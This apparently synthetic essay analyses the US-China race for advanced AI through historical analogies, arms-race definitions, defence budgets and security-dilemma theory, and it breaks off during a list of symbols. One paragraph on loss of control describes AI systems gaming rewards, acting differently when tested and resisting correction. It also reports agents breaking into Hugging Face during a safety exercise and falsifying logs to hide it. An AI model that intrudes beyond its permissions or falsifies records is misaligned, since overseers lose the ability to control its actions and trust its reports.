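# The US-China race for advanced AI and its historical analogies

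## The US-China contest over AI and the use of history to judge it

The United States and China are the two leading powers in artificial intelligence (AI), and they compete to build the most capable systems and to draw wealth and military strength from them. Private companies build most of these systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in the United States and Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba in China. The two governments set the rules, buy the products and try to hold each other back. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two races, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. The races are separate, because American companies would still compete with one another if China had no AI industry.

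Frontier AI means the most capable general AI models at a given time. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. A few researchers think it has already arrived, and many expect it within a decade. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field, and it is still hypothetical. But the Trump administration also uses "superintelligence" as its preferred name for AI in general, according to The Straits Times in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). So when Donald Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in November 2026 that the United States leads the world in superintelligence, he meant existing AI.

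The contest extends to the advanced chips, electricity, skilled people and money needed to train and run frontier models. Ferguson says that elite engineers and data scientists number in the hundreds, and that capital markets may have to finance up to $9 trillion of spending over five years. Taiwan, which Beijing claims, makes nearly all of the most sophisticated chips, and China has no access to the Dutch machines it would need to make them at scale. But China is ahead in generating electricity and can build data centres faster. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, wrote with Ferguson and Lisa Klaassen in *Foreign Affairs* in October 2026 that each country is strong roughly where the other is weak. The Chinese site 虎嗅网 carried the essay as *谷歌前CEO与斯坦福学者联合撰文* (2026).

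The AI contest most resembles older rivalries in its military uses. During the war with Iran in 2026, the Pentagon relied on Palantir's Maven Smart System, which worked alongside Anthropic's Claude model to analyse data for operations. Ferguson thinks press accounts of this almost certainly exaggerate AI's contribution, but also almost certainly frighten America's adversaries. Yet AI is a general-purpose technology, used across the economy as electricity is, and the same models also write software and help with research. A commentary in Arab News argues that the rivalry is harder to manage than one over bombs because one model can both advance science and help to deliver lethal effects.

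### Why a race worries people

The hurry to build advanced AI comes from a belief that the winner will gain great power. "Whoever wins that race, is probably going to win, period," Trump told reporters in July 2026. The Asia Research Institute's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026) quotes the remark with alarm. Some writers expect the first country to reach superintelligence to gain a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals. This makes time spent on safeguards (the tests, limits, security measures and rules that should keep a system from causing serious harm) look like a disadvantage, because a company that tests a model for six more months gives less careful competitors time to catch up or pull ahead.

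Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, see three dangers: the rival may win, the race may cause a war, and people may lose control of the AI they build. Past arms races also threatened defeat and war, but loss of control is new. They argue that a race makes it more likely because building AGI without regard for safety is quicker and easier than building it safely. A race leaves less time for safety research and diverts money from it. It also encourages secrecy, which makes public debate harder, and discourages the two countries from working on safety together. When several developers compete, the least cautious may determine the outcome for everyone. Even careful officials could knowingly accept a sizeable risk of disaster if they thought defeat was worse, in the spirit of the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red".

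Loss of control is a worry because nobody yet knows how to make sure that an AI system pursues the goals its makers intend, which is known as the alignment problem. Developers train a system in large part by rewarding behaviour that looks right, rather than programming its goals directly, and the reward is only a stand-in for what they want. A capable system can find unintended ways to collect the reward. It may also behave well in training for reasons its trainers cannot see, then behave differently in use; frontier systems can often detect when they are being tested, and sometimes adjust their behaviour. Almost whatever its goals are, a system is more likely to reach them if it keeps running and gains resources, so a very capable one might resist correction without any malice towards people. Smaller failures of control have already happened. In July 2026, nearly 700 agents (AI programs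 that act without step-by-step instruction) built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and tried to conceal it by falsifying logs, according to VOA, citing Reuters.

It is unclear how far this applies to more capable systems. Rendall and colleagues accept that superintelligence might not conflict with human aims, though they cite a 2023 survey in which 40 per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI by 2043. In *The National Insecurity of AI* (2024), the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison writes that he came away from a week of discussion among former officials and business leaders convinced that no one knows how likely the gravest risks are or what to do about them. Both governments publicly concede that there is something to fear. According to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*,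 China's president, Xi Jinping, said at a summit in November 2026 that the two countries must keep AI under human control. Trump said at the same summit that "we have to be careful".

### Arguing from history

People who must decide with so little knowledge look for precedents, and Allison tells them to. His favourite comes from Thucydides, who wrote that the rise of Athens, and the fear that it instilled in Sparta, made war between them inevitable. Allison coined the term "Thucydides's Trap" for the danger when a rising power threatens to displace a ruling one, and Allison (2020) compares China and the United States today to Germany and Britain a century ago. In the 2024 essay he places AI at the forefront of "the fiercest Thucydidean rivalry history has ever seen". KEDT's *From Ancient Greece, Lessons On The Risk Of A Modern, Accidental War* (2017) reports that he studied 16 such rivalries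 over five centuries and found that 12 ended in war. Xi asked Trump in Beijing in May 2026 whether their countries could overcome the trap, CNA reported in *Xi's 'Thucydides' Trap' warning during summit with Trump revives debate*. In Washington that September, Xi said that it "can be overcome", according to Wang in *How US and China can nimbly escape the Thucydides Trap* (2026).

The atomic bomb is the other common precedent. *The Path to AI Arms Control*, which former US secretary of state Henry A. Kissinger wrote with Allison in October 2023, calls for talks between Washington and Beijing. The American and Soviet governments were deadly enemies but still found common interests, such as preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, and Kissinger and Allison hope the two AI superpowers will do the same.

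Ferguson's June 2026 paper compares the US lead in AI to the four years from August 1945 when only the United States had the atomic bomb. Anthropic had recently developed Mythos, a model that could find and exploit flaws in the software that runs most of the world's servers, and Ferguson expected China to be without such a model for at least six months. A Chinese leader who doubted American self-restraint might decide to act first, most obviously by taking control of the waters around Taiwan and of Taiwan's leading chipmaker. Ferguson therefore wants the two countries to negotiate AI arms control immediately.

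Other precedents lead to different advice. Schmidt, Ferguson and Klaassen compare the two countries to empires. According to the version of their argument on 虎嗅网, empires seldom fall to a challenger and more often exhaust themselves on their own upkeep, so debt is the thing to watch. According to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026), Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit that AI is the greatest technological transformation since the Industrial Revolution and concluded that nobody should be allowed to stifle it. Because the advice depends on the precedent, it matters how one judges which precedents are good.

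An argument from historical analogy carries a conclusion over from a finished case to an unfinished one. Written out, it goes like this:

- Case A had certain features, F, and ended in outcome O.
- The features F brought about O.
- Case B has F as well.
- So B will probably end in O too.

Disputes about historical analogies tend to become lists of similarities and differences between the two cases, many of them irrelevant. A similarity supports the argument, or a difference weakens it, only if it involves the features that caused the outcome in the earlier case. Those features are hard to identify because nobody can rerun history with one of them removed.

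James Lewis, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), rejects all talk of an AI arms race. He objects that AI is a software tool, not a weapon, and that most of it comes from companies seeking profit. This alone does not invalidate the comparison, since two governments can fear each other's lead in a technology that is not a weapon. His stronger objection is about measurement. In earlier races, one could see who was ahead by counting battleships, missiles or bombs, but he says there are so many statistics about AI that a careful selection can support any story. If counting helped drive or stop the earlier races, then AI lacks a feature that their outcome depended on.

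Kissinger and Allison dismiss proposals to pause AI, or to put a global body in charge of it, because similar plans for the bomb failed. In 1946 the Soviet Union rejected an American scheme to place all atomic weapons under a United Nations authority. Any such scheme requires leading states to subordinate their sovereignty, which they guard as closely now as they did then, so this half of the nuclear analogy holds up fairly well. The analogy gives weaker support to their hope for arms control. By their own account, limits on nuclear weapons emerged where each side could verify what the other was doing, and the weapons were physical objects that could be counted. AI is digital, though the chips and data centres it runs on are physical, which restores some of the likeness. But Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will, in the long run, let people build superintelligence on widely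 accessible hardware.

Ferguson calls his own analogy "admittedly imperfect", and it fails on the point his argument most depends on. He observes that the Soviets would not discuss limits until they had caught up, then argues that China needs to discuss them now because it is behind and open to attack. But the Soviet Union of 1946 was also behind and open to attack, and it refused. Ferguson distinguishes the two cases by saying that Truman's government restrained itself and that Trump's shows far less sign of doing so. That could just as well lead Beijing to distrust a treaty as to want one, and the precedent gives no basis for predicting which.

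Allison's count of wars has the advantage of not depending on a single case. But 12 wars in 16 cases imply a three-in-four chance of war between the United States and China only if their rivalry is comparable to the others in the set. As KEDT pointed out, the major powers have not fought each other directly since the Second World War. All 12 wars would therefore predate nuclear deterrence, which may well affect F.

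### Five questions for each case

The obvious test cases for AI are the naval race between Britain and Germany before 1914 and the American-Soviet nuclear build-up. Five questions help identify what caused the outcome of each and whether the same causes are present between the United States and China.

1. Who was catching up? In Thucydides's formula the ruling power takes fright at the rising one. Ferguson puts the rational fear on the other side, with a China that is behind and watches the United States arm. The remedy depends on which it is. A frightened leader wants to know that the follower will not overturn the existing order, and a frightened follower wants to know that the leader will not exploit its lead while it lasts.

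2. Could each side count the other's arms? AI escapes easy counting, as Rendall and colleagues note, and two governments that cannot measure the balance of power may both go to war expecting to win. Counting does not always calm people down, though. An accurate count can reveal a gap that is frightening in itself.

3. Who gained from alarm? Lewis regards declarations of an arms race as, usually, tools for extracting money or criticising incumbents. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a full-page newspaper advertisement that Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the company Scale AI, took out the day after he attended Trump's inauguration in January 2025, to tell the new president that America "must win the AI war". People with something to sell can still be right, of course. So one also has to ask whether anyone without a stake had checked the claim.

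4. Did fear change what the rivals built? Two countries can build quickly side by side, each for reasons of its own. If American companies would have made the same models at the same pace without China, because they were chasing revenue and one another, then fear of China explains little and calming it would slow little down.

5. How did it end? The nuclear rivalry produced treaties and no nuclear war, which sounds encouraging. But by Allison's account John F. Kennedy put the risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 at somewhere between one in three and even. Had it gone the other way, anyone left to draw the analogy would be drawing the opposite lesson from almost the same facts.

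## What counts as an arms race, and whether this is one

Political scientists use the term "arms race" more narrowly than journalists do. By their definition, two countries are in an arms race when each builds up its military power unusually fast in response to the other. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, applied this definition to AI in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) and concluded that there was no AI arms race.

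He took his definition from Michael Wallace, who set out several conditions in 1979. The countries' foreign and defence policies must depend heavily on each other, and their capabilities must be roughly comparable. Their military spending must grow abnormally fast at the same time. This growth must come from the competition between them, not from domestic pressures that would exist anyway, such as a politician's desire to bring work to a shipyard in his district. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at more than 10 per cent, sometimes reaching 20 or 25. Other scholars use different thresholds, and some give no number, but growth well above normal is a common criterion.

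Modernisation, technology races and adoption races resemble arms races but are milder. A country modernises when it replaces old equipment with new technology. On Wallace's definition this isn't an arms race, even if the country has a particular enemy in mind, so long as its spending grows at a normal rate. A technology race is a contest to develop a technology first, whether or not it is a weapon. Scharre thinks the United States and China may well be in a race to adopt AI across their industries. In October 2025 he told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez that the military contest is also mainly one of adoption. He thinks working out what to do with the tank or the aeroplane mattered more than getting it first. The distinction matters because a treaty that limits weapons could slow an arms race but would do little to slow two armies that are learning to use the same software.

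### Military budgets and private money

Scharre accepts that the United States and China arguably meet the conditions of rivalry and comparable strength. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* lists China first among threats. Scharre thinks the comparison fails on spending. The American figures have changed a good deal since he wrote in 2021.

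In April 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for $1.5 trillion for the 2027 fiscal year, 42 per cent more than the current year's budget, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). That growth would be far above Wallace's threshold. But $350 billion of the request depended on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass spending by a simple majority. Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’* reported that reconciliation appeared to be blocked as a government shutdown deadline of 11 December approached. Senator Chris Coons, the top Democrat on the defence spending subcommittee, expected a final figure closer to $1 trillion, according to a summary in Defense Daily's *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF*. A 42 per cent increase to $1.5 trillion implies a current budget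 of about $1.06 trillion, so Coons's figure would mean little or no growth.

China's official defence budget rose by 7 per cent in 2026 to about $277 billion, according to AFP's *China raises defence budget by 7% for 2026* (2026). It had risen by 7.2 per cent in each of the previous three years, according to OODA Loop's *China amps up its 2026 defense budget by 7%*. This growth is faster than Wallace's normal rate but slower than the growth in his arms races. Outsiders believe that China spends more than it publishes. CSIS's *What Does China Really Spend on its Military?* cites two independent estimates for 2025, of $335.5 billion and $341 billion, against an official figure of about $246.5 billion. But hidden spending raises the growth rate only if it grows faster than the published budget, and over the long run it seems more likely to have grown more slowly. In 2002 the US Defense Department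 thought that China might be spending four times its official budget or more. By 2025 it estimated that China was spending 32 to 63 per cent more than its official budget.

AI is a small part of American defence spending, though the Pentagon wants it to be much larger. Scharre cited a Bloomberg Government estimate of about $5 billion for AI research and development in 2020, or roughly 0.7 per cent of the defence budget, and in the interview with Rodriguez he put the share at roughly 1 per cent. The 2027 request included $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, about 3 per cent of the total, and $53.6 billion to expand drone production, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. Counting all the drone money as AI would raise the share to about 7 per cent, but this would be an overestimate because people still steer many drones by remote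 control.

Most of the drone money in the request is for one office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which received $225.9 million in 2026. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026) calculated an increase of 24,070 per cent. That figure greatly exaggerates the change, because some of the increase is presumably money that other offices used to spend. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request brings "all unmanned efforts" together for the first time, including training and maintenance. DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026) gives a fairer baseline, the $13.4 billion that officials sought for autonomous systems in 2026, which makes the rise about fourfold. ExecutiveGov, which includes weapons for shooting drones down, reports that the total would triple to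 more than $74 billion.

Even a threefold rise in one year far exceeds what Wallace required. But the Pentagon put only $1 billion of the group's money in the ordinary budget and left the rest to reconciliation. The Senate committee's bill would give the group another $3 billion. Jules Hurst, the Pentagon's acting budget chief, said officials used reconciliation partly for one-time increases. A one-time increase would not by itself amount to an arms race, which involves rapid growth year after year.

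There seems to be no reliable public total for China's military spending on AI. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, draws on 2,857 AI-related contract awards that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024. They went to 1,560 organisations, so the activity is broad. But one contract can be worth a thousand times as much as another, and we can't work out AI's share of the military budget, or how fast AI spending is growing, from the number of contracts. Wallace's test requires both sides to speed up at once, and nobody can check whether China is doing so in military AI.

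It is also hard to tell how much of the American increase is a reaction to China. The group absorbed Replicator, a Biden-era programme to buy thousands of cheap drones, particularly for the Pacific, where China is the obvious opponent. But Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, explaining the new request to DefenseScoop, pointed to Ukraine's ability to fight with drones cheaply and in large numbers. If the Pentagon would have bought the drones anyway because of the war in Ukraine, rivalry with China explains only part of the rise.

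Private companies spend far more on AI than either military. Ferguson's upper estimate of $9 trillion over five years averages $1.8 trillion a year, more than the whole Pentagon request and about 39 times what the Pentagon wanted for AI infrastructure. Much of that money may never be spent, but his estimate would have to be too high by a very large factor for military AI spending to exceed private spending. The American private sector invests almost three times as much in AI as China does, by James Lewis's count for CEPA, and the leading companies are not building weapons.

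| Criterion | United States | China | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close rivalry, comparable strength | Senate committee lists China first among threats | World's second-largest defence budget | Arguably |
| Total military spending grows by more than 10% a year | 42% requested for 2027, with far less likely | 7% in 2026 | No |
| Military AI spending grows by more than 10% a year | Three- to fourfold rise requested for drones, mostly without approval | No reliable total | Cannot be measured |
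| The rival causes the growth | Partly China, partly lessons from Ukraine | Contract counts do not reveal motives | Cannot be measured |
| The spending is military | AI about 1% of the defence budget in 2025, and private spending far larger | Private investment about a third of the American level, military total unknown | Mostly not |

So the contest does not currently meet Wallace's definition. Congress could change that for the United States by approving the full request several years running, but China would have to speed up as well.

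### A technology more like electricity than a missile

Scharre objects to the label for a different reason. Like Lewis, he says that AI is not a weapon, and he compares it to electricity, the internal combustion engine and computer networks. Countries that industrialised early became powerful because their whole economies grew. Britain and Germany more than doubled their output per person between 1830 and 1890, while Russia's rose by only 7 per cent. Between 1790 and 1900, Europe's share of the world's manufacturing rose from about a quarter to 62 per cent, while China's fell from about a third to 6 per cent. By 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled more than 80 per cent of the world's land. Scharre expects the larger long-term advantages of AI to come from civilian uses too. But a Chinese official who knows what happened to China in the nineteenth century could read those figures as a reason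 to race harder.

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that countries gain more from spreading a general-purpose technology through the economy, which takes decades, than from inventing it first. On his account, the United States overtook Britain in the late nineteenth century, even though Germany led in some of the most advanced science, because it trained large numbers of ordinary engineers who could put new machines to use across many industries. If AI follows this pattern, a lead of a few months in frontier models matters less than how many factories, hospitals and offices can use them well.

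Schmid, Diehl and Reuter (2025), in *Das gefährliche Bild des „KI-Wettrüstens“*, propose calling the contest a "geopolitical innovation race" rather than an arms race. PEASEC, the Darmstadt research group to which two of them belong, describes their finding as a middle ground in which governments treat innovation as part of national security but also pursue it for prosperity and status, and countries rarely take the chances they have to cooperate across borders.

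Two armies can still race over the military uses of a civilian technology. Tanks, for example, are weapons that use a general-purpose technology, the combustion engine. Researchers who read thousands of Chinese procurement requests found the military testing AI for unmanned combat vehicles, cyber defence, ship tracking and finding targets, according to The Decoder. Eslami, Vieira and colleagues do use the term "arms race" in *The geopolitics of AI-driven arms races*, and look for such races in command systems and military doctrine. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) write in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* that arms race dynamics are "already observable", citing the exchange of knowledge between China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and the spread of AI that has proved itself in smaller wars. This is good evidence that militaries copy one another, but they would also do so in a contest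 over adoption, and none of it shows how fast either side is building.

Scharre himself allows for one kind of race that would not show up in budgets. If one army's machines react faster than people can, its opponents may feel they have to remove people from the decision too. He compares this to evolution, in which predators and prey can both become faster without either gaining on the other. An "arms race in speed" would fall outside Wallace's definition but could still make both countries less safe, because leaders might be unable to stop a war once it began.

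The comparison with electricity also depends on what AI becomes. No country gained a decisive advantage over all others by being first to electrify. If superintelligence would provide one, the data centre that trains it matters more to the military balance than a shipyard does, whoever owns it, and counting military budgets misses most of the competition. Even then, the contest would not necessarily be an arms race between states, because American companies are also racing one another, and Wallace excluded growth driven by domestic competition.

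A University of Chicago thesis, *AI and the Logic of Arms Racing* (2026), widens the definition of an arms race to cover three types. In a latent race, countries compete for the resources that make weapons possible, such as chips, computing power, factories, skilled people and minerals. In a conventional race, they compete over forces they can deploy. In an existential race, they believe that the nation or the regime will not survive unless they compete. According to the thesis, latent races are the most closely associated with war, conventional ones can end in anything from escalation to stalemate, and existential ones can encourage rivals to cooperate. It concludes that the competition over AI fits all three descriptions but is mainly a latent race.

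The idea of a latent race fits the figures better than Wallace's definition does, because most of the money goes on chips and data centres. It also explains how two governments might alarm each other while their military budgets grow at ordinary rates. But the existential category describes how people think about a race, while the other two describe what they are buying. One purchase of chips can therefore be both latent and existential, and the typology associates it with both war and cooperation. The forecast depends almost entirely on the judgment that AI is "mainly" latent, so it would change if a leader came to see AI as a matter of survival, even if spending stayed the same.

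### Do arms races cause wars?

The name matters partly because people expect arms races to end in war. Statistical studies have tested this expectation by comparing interstate military disputes that followed an arms race with those that did not.

| Study | Wars after an arms race | Wars without one |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace (1979) | 23 of 28 disputes (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl (1983) | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
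| Sample (1997) | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |
| Provisional recount, strategic rivals only | 20 of 95 (21%) | 180 of 2,229 (8%) |

Wallace's result looked overwhelming, and he published it while Washington was debating whether to accept the SALT II treaty on nuclear arms. To identify arms races, he estimated how fast each country's military spending was growing and multiplied the two rates. The product was meant to be high only when both countries were arming quickly, but it could also be high when one was arming very quickly and the other modestly, so a build-up by one side could be counted as a race. He also split the world wars into many separate pairs of countries, which supplied most of his 23 wars. One pair was the Soviet Union and Japan in 1945, years into the Second World War.

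Paul Diehl (1983), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, criticised both the index and the coding, and could not reproduce the result. War was still about twice as common after an arms race in his figures, but only three wars followed one, so the difference could easily have been chance. Susan Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, ran the test again with several measures of arms races and several sets of disputes. The link was positive and statistically significant every time, and it held when she removed the disputed pairs from the world wars. The figures in the table come from one of her tests, which used Diehl's index. So there is probably a link, but a much weaker one than Wallace reported. About three-quarters of the disputes that followed an arms race did not become wars.

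Whether arms races cause wars is harder to establish. If two countries claim the same province, the dispute gives both a reason to arm and makes any border clash more likely to grow into a war. Arms races and wars would then occur together even if the weapons made no difference. In *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, Crescenzi and Diehl (1998) replied to Sample by asking for tests of whether the relationship is direct, indirect or spurious.

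A partial remedy is to compare rivals only with other rivals, as Gibler and colleagues did in 2005 with a list of arms races between states that were already strategic rivals. The last row of the table repeats this comparison with newer data, and the gap remains. This rules out that the earlier studies had merely compared enemies with countries that had little to fight about. But rivalries vary in intensity from year to year, and governments tend to arm when they think war is getting closer. Separating the effect of the weapons from that of the hostility would require build-ups that began for reasons unrelated to the danger of war, and there are few of those.

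The dispute studies also leave out any success that arming may have had, because if a country's new weapons deterred its rival from starting a dispute, there was no dispute to count. And some wars have followed from arming too little. History News Network's *Do Arms Races Cause Wars?* attributes the Second World War to the failure of France, Britain and the United States to outgun Germany, Italy and Japan. Britain's foreign secretary, Lord Grey, had said in 1914 that the arms race had made war inevitable, and the peacemakers of 1919 had made disarmament one of the aims of the League of Nations.

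## Security dilemmas, spirals and self-fulfilling fears

If arms races help to cause wars, they probably do so through fear. A country that arms to protect itself can frighten a neighbour into arming too, even if neither wants to attack. Political scientists call this the security dilemma: what one state does to make itself safer makes another less safe.

John Herz coined the term "security dilemma" in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). He traced the problem to anarchy, by which he meant only that groups live side by side with no authority above them. Each group gathers power to escape the power of the others. This makes the others less secure, so they prepare for the worst, and a "vicious circle" begins. In his account, this can happen even if no group is greedy or mistaken. The Quincy Institute's *Does Anyone Still Understand the ‘Security Dilemma’?* (2022) lists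 putting forces on alert and forming alliances as triggers, along with weapons.

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Robert Jervis (1978) observes that householders can bar their windows without threatening their neighbours, but states can seldom protect themselves so harmlessly. A navy strong enough to guard its own country's shipping, for example, can also cut off another country's. A peaceful government also cannot guarantee that its successors will be peaceful, so its neighbours have to consider what a different leader might do with the same ships.

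Jervis borrows a story from Rousseau to show how people who want the same thing can fail to get it. A group of hunters can trap a stag, and all eat well, if everyone stays at his post. But if any of them leaves to catch a rabbit, the stag escapes. They all prefer the stag, but a hunter who doubts the others will go for the rabbit, and if he voices his doubts he gives the others a reason to doubt him. Governments may not even consider mutual restraint. In 1903 a British army memorandum compared what would happen if only Britain built a railway near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, if only Russia did, and if both did. It favoured building, and Jervis notes that it never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build.

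In Jervis's view, the dilemma depends mainly on how much a state would lose by trusting a rival that then cheats. A state that could survive the betrayal can wait for clear evidence, but one that could not has to act on the first ambiguous sign. Beliefs about decisive advantage therefore matter a great deal for AI. A government has almost no room for error if it expects superintelligence to bring such an advantage, but plenty if it expects AI to spread as slowly as electricity did. Two governments with these different expectations could make opposite decisions after reading the same report on a rival's new data centre.

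### Jervis's four worlds

Jervis argues that two features of military technology make the security dilemma milder or worse. The first is whether attack or defence has the advantage. Attack has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to protect one's own. In an arms race, if a dollar of defence cancels more than a dollar of attacking forces, each side can answer the other's latest build-up with a smaller one. In a crisis, if the side that strikes first is likely to win, even a peaceful government has a reason to attack before its rival does.

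The other feature is whether people can tell offensive arms from defensive ones. If they can, a peaceful state can buy arms that threaten nobody, and others can recognize an aggressor by what it buys. Combining the two features produces four worlds.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive and defensive arms look alike | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states arm as aggressors do, and may feel they must strike first | A security dilemma, but both sides can be fairly safe at once |
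| Offensive and defensive arms look different | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible, with some warning | Doubly stable |

Jervis thinks most of history belongs in the top right of the table, since attacking is usually harder than defending but armies can generally do both. Europe before 1914 came closer to the top left, largely because its leaders believed that attack had the advantage. Trench warfare later showed that they were wrong. So a technology can produce the dangers of the worst world if enough people believe it favours the attacker, even if it doesn't.

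For AI, that belief is disputed. Rendall and colleagues report fears that AI will help attackers to invent biological weapons, or to find the submarines and mobile launchers that let a country hit back after a nuclear strike. Another fear is that AI will make a perfect missile defence possible, which would leave a country freer to attack because it need not fear retaliation. The political scientist James Fearon replies that countermeasures could thwart such efforts and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Others expect spies to erase any lead before its owner can use it.

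The answer may also differ between uses. A model that finds flaws in software helps an intruder break in, but it also helps the software's owner fix the flaws first. Who benefits more depends on who has the model and how quickly the owner can fix them. The most frightening claims concern systems that nobody has built, so there is little evidence to settle them. Rendall and colleagues add that fear of a first strike could make governments quick to attack in a crisis, even if the fear was unjustified.

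There is less doubt about whether people can tell offensive AI from defensive AI. Mostly they can't. The same chips can train a model that designs medicines or one that plans air strikes, and a photograph of a data centre does not reveal which. In an Oxford master's thesis, *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race* (2025), Kot argues that the difficulty depends on the country as well as the technology. Two things make it worse:

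- Private companies may be subordinate to the state. A company that cannot refuse its government is more likely to hand over a civilian technology for military use.
- Civilian and military industries may be closely integrated. The more they share, the more likely it is that a civilian invention will reach the army.

Kot applies this to American export controls, the legal limits on selling advanced chips and other goods to China. From the 1990s Washington tried to approve sales to civilian users and refuse those that would directly and significantly strengthen the Chinese military. But Xi Jinping drew companies and the military closer together, and American officials found it increasingly hard to tell which buyers were civilian. In Kot's account, this helps explain why they went from restricting particular users to restricting the whole country.

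The account is plausible, and the wide spread of the Chinese military's AI contracts is consistent with it. But it rests on one case, as Kot acknowledges, and cause and effect are hard to separate, because officials who already feared China for other reasons might have judged its companies more harshly. Kot also warns against drawing too sharp a contrast between a free-market United States and a state-run China. A Chinese official could ask the same questions about American companies, and would notice that the Pentagon used Anthropic's Claude in the war with Iran.

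AI therefore belongs in the top row of Jervis's table, where offensive and defensive postures can't be told apart, and the disagreement is over whether offense or defense has the advantage. A few measures do look purely defensive. Jervis gave the example of hardening missile silos, which doesn't make it easier for a state to attack others. Protecting AI models against theft is similar, though it also makes it harder for a rival to check that nothing alarming is happening inside the laboratory.

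### When firmness backfires, and when softness does

In a security dilemma, a government must decide how to treat a rival whose intentions it cannot observe. Jervis's 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* describes two ways to get this wrong. The MIT OpenCourseWare handout *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"* compares them.

In the spiral model, a government threatens or punishes its rival and expects better behaviour, but the rival becomes frightened or angry and more hostile. The government concludes that it was too mild and punishes the rival again. Two countries with only minor differences can end up at war this way, and the remedy is conciliation.

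In the deterrence model, a government's mistake is to try to satisfy an ambitious rival with concessions. The rival concludes that threats work and demands more. When the government finally stands firm, the rival doesn't believe it, goes too far and starts a war. The model's remedy is to stand firm from the start, which would make matters worse in a spiral.

People often miss their own part in a spiral. They think circumstances forced them to act harshly, and they assume that the other side knows this. Jervis cites a 1949 Senate hearing on the treaty that created NATO. Senator Tom Connally compared the treaty to a law against burglary, which only burglars need fear, and Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed. By that reasoning, a Soviet objection to the treaty proved Soviet guilt. But understanding the security dilemma can also lead to mistakes. Jervis thinks the British were so alert to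 it in the 1930s that they mistook Hitler for a man with limited and legitimate grievances.

Fear can also grow without any such bias, as Andrew Kydd showed with a mathematical model of an arms race in *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (1997). Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that its rival is an aggressor. It expects an aggressor to build up its arms nine times in ten, and a country that only wants to be safe to do so six times in ten. If it sees a build-up, it should raise its estimate to about 27 per cent. The government has made no error, but it is more afraid, and if it responds with its own build-up, its rival becomes more afraid too.

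The same build-up fits both models, because frightened countries and ambitious ones both arm. How strong the evidence of ambition is depends on how often a frightened country would also build up. If such countries did so only two times in ten, the government should raise its estimate of the chance that its rival is ambitious to about 53 per cent. With the original numbers, a rival that did not build up would bring the estimate down to about 6 per cent, a much bigger change than the build-up caused. A peaceful state therefore has a reason to hold back where it safely can.

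How a state responds to concessions and confrontation distinguishes the models better than the number of weapons it has. Jervis expects a merely insecure state to reduce its arms if others conciliate it and to reply in kind if they confront it, whereas an aggressor would take the concession and ask for more. A government can test this with concessions small enough that losing them would do little harm, and Jervis recommends splitting large bargains into small ones for much the same reason. The test can fail, because a patient aggressor might behave well until the stakes were high enough.

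The timing of a rival's moves is another clue to whether it is acting out of fear or ambition. If it speeds up after each of the other side's moves and slows down when the other side does, it is probably reacting out of fear. If it carries on regardless, it may be ambitious, but it may also have unrelated reasons, such as companies competing for customers. Accepting inspections or giving up weapons useful only for attack is also a clue, because an aggressor would lose more by it than a frightened state would. The second of these is hard to do with AI, because so few AI systems are useful only for attack.

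The MIT handout adds that concessions are riskier when they strengthen the other side for the next dispute. Advanced chips seem a clear case, because a buyer that turned out to be hostile would keep both the chips and the models it had trained on them. Exchanging information about accidents would be a less risky way to test a rival's intentions, but it would also give weaker evidence of them.

It is unclear whether governments weigh evidence of this kind. Keren Yarhi-Milo, a political scientist, found surprisingly little research on which signs leaders and their intelligence services use to judge an adversary's intentions. American analysts argued about Soviet military strength throughout the Cold War, but few scholars had examined how far their assessments shaped political decisions. In the 1976 book, Jervis suggested that people debating policy ask what the adversary could do that would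 count against their own view. Someone who sees a rival's build-up as aggression and its restraint as a trick could not name any such action.

### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British mathematician and Quaker who served in an ambulance unit during the First World War, reduced the arms race to two equations:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The symbols have the following meanings:

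- x and y are the two countries' levels of arms, which one could measure by annual military spending.
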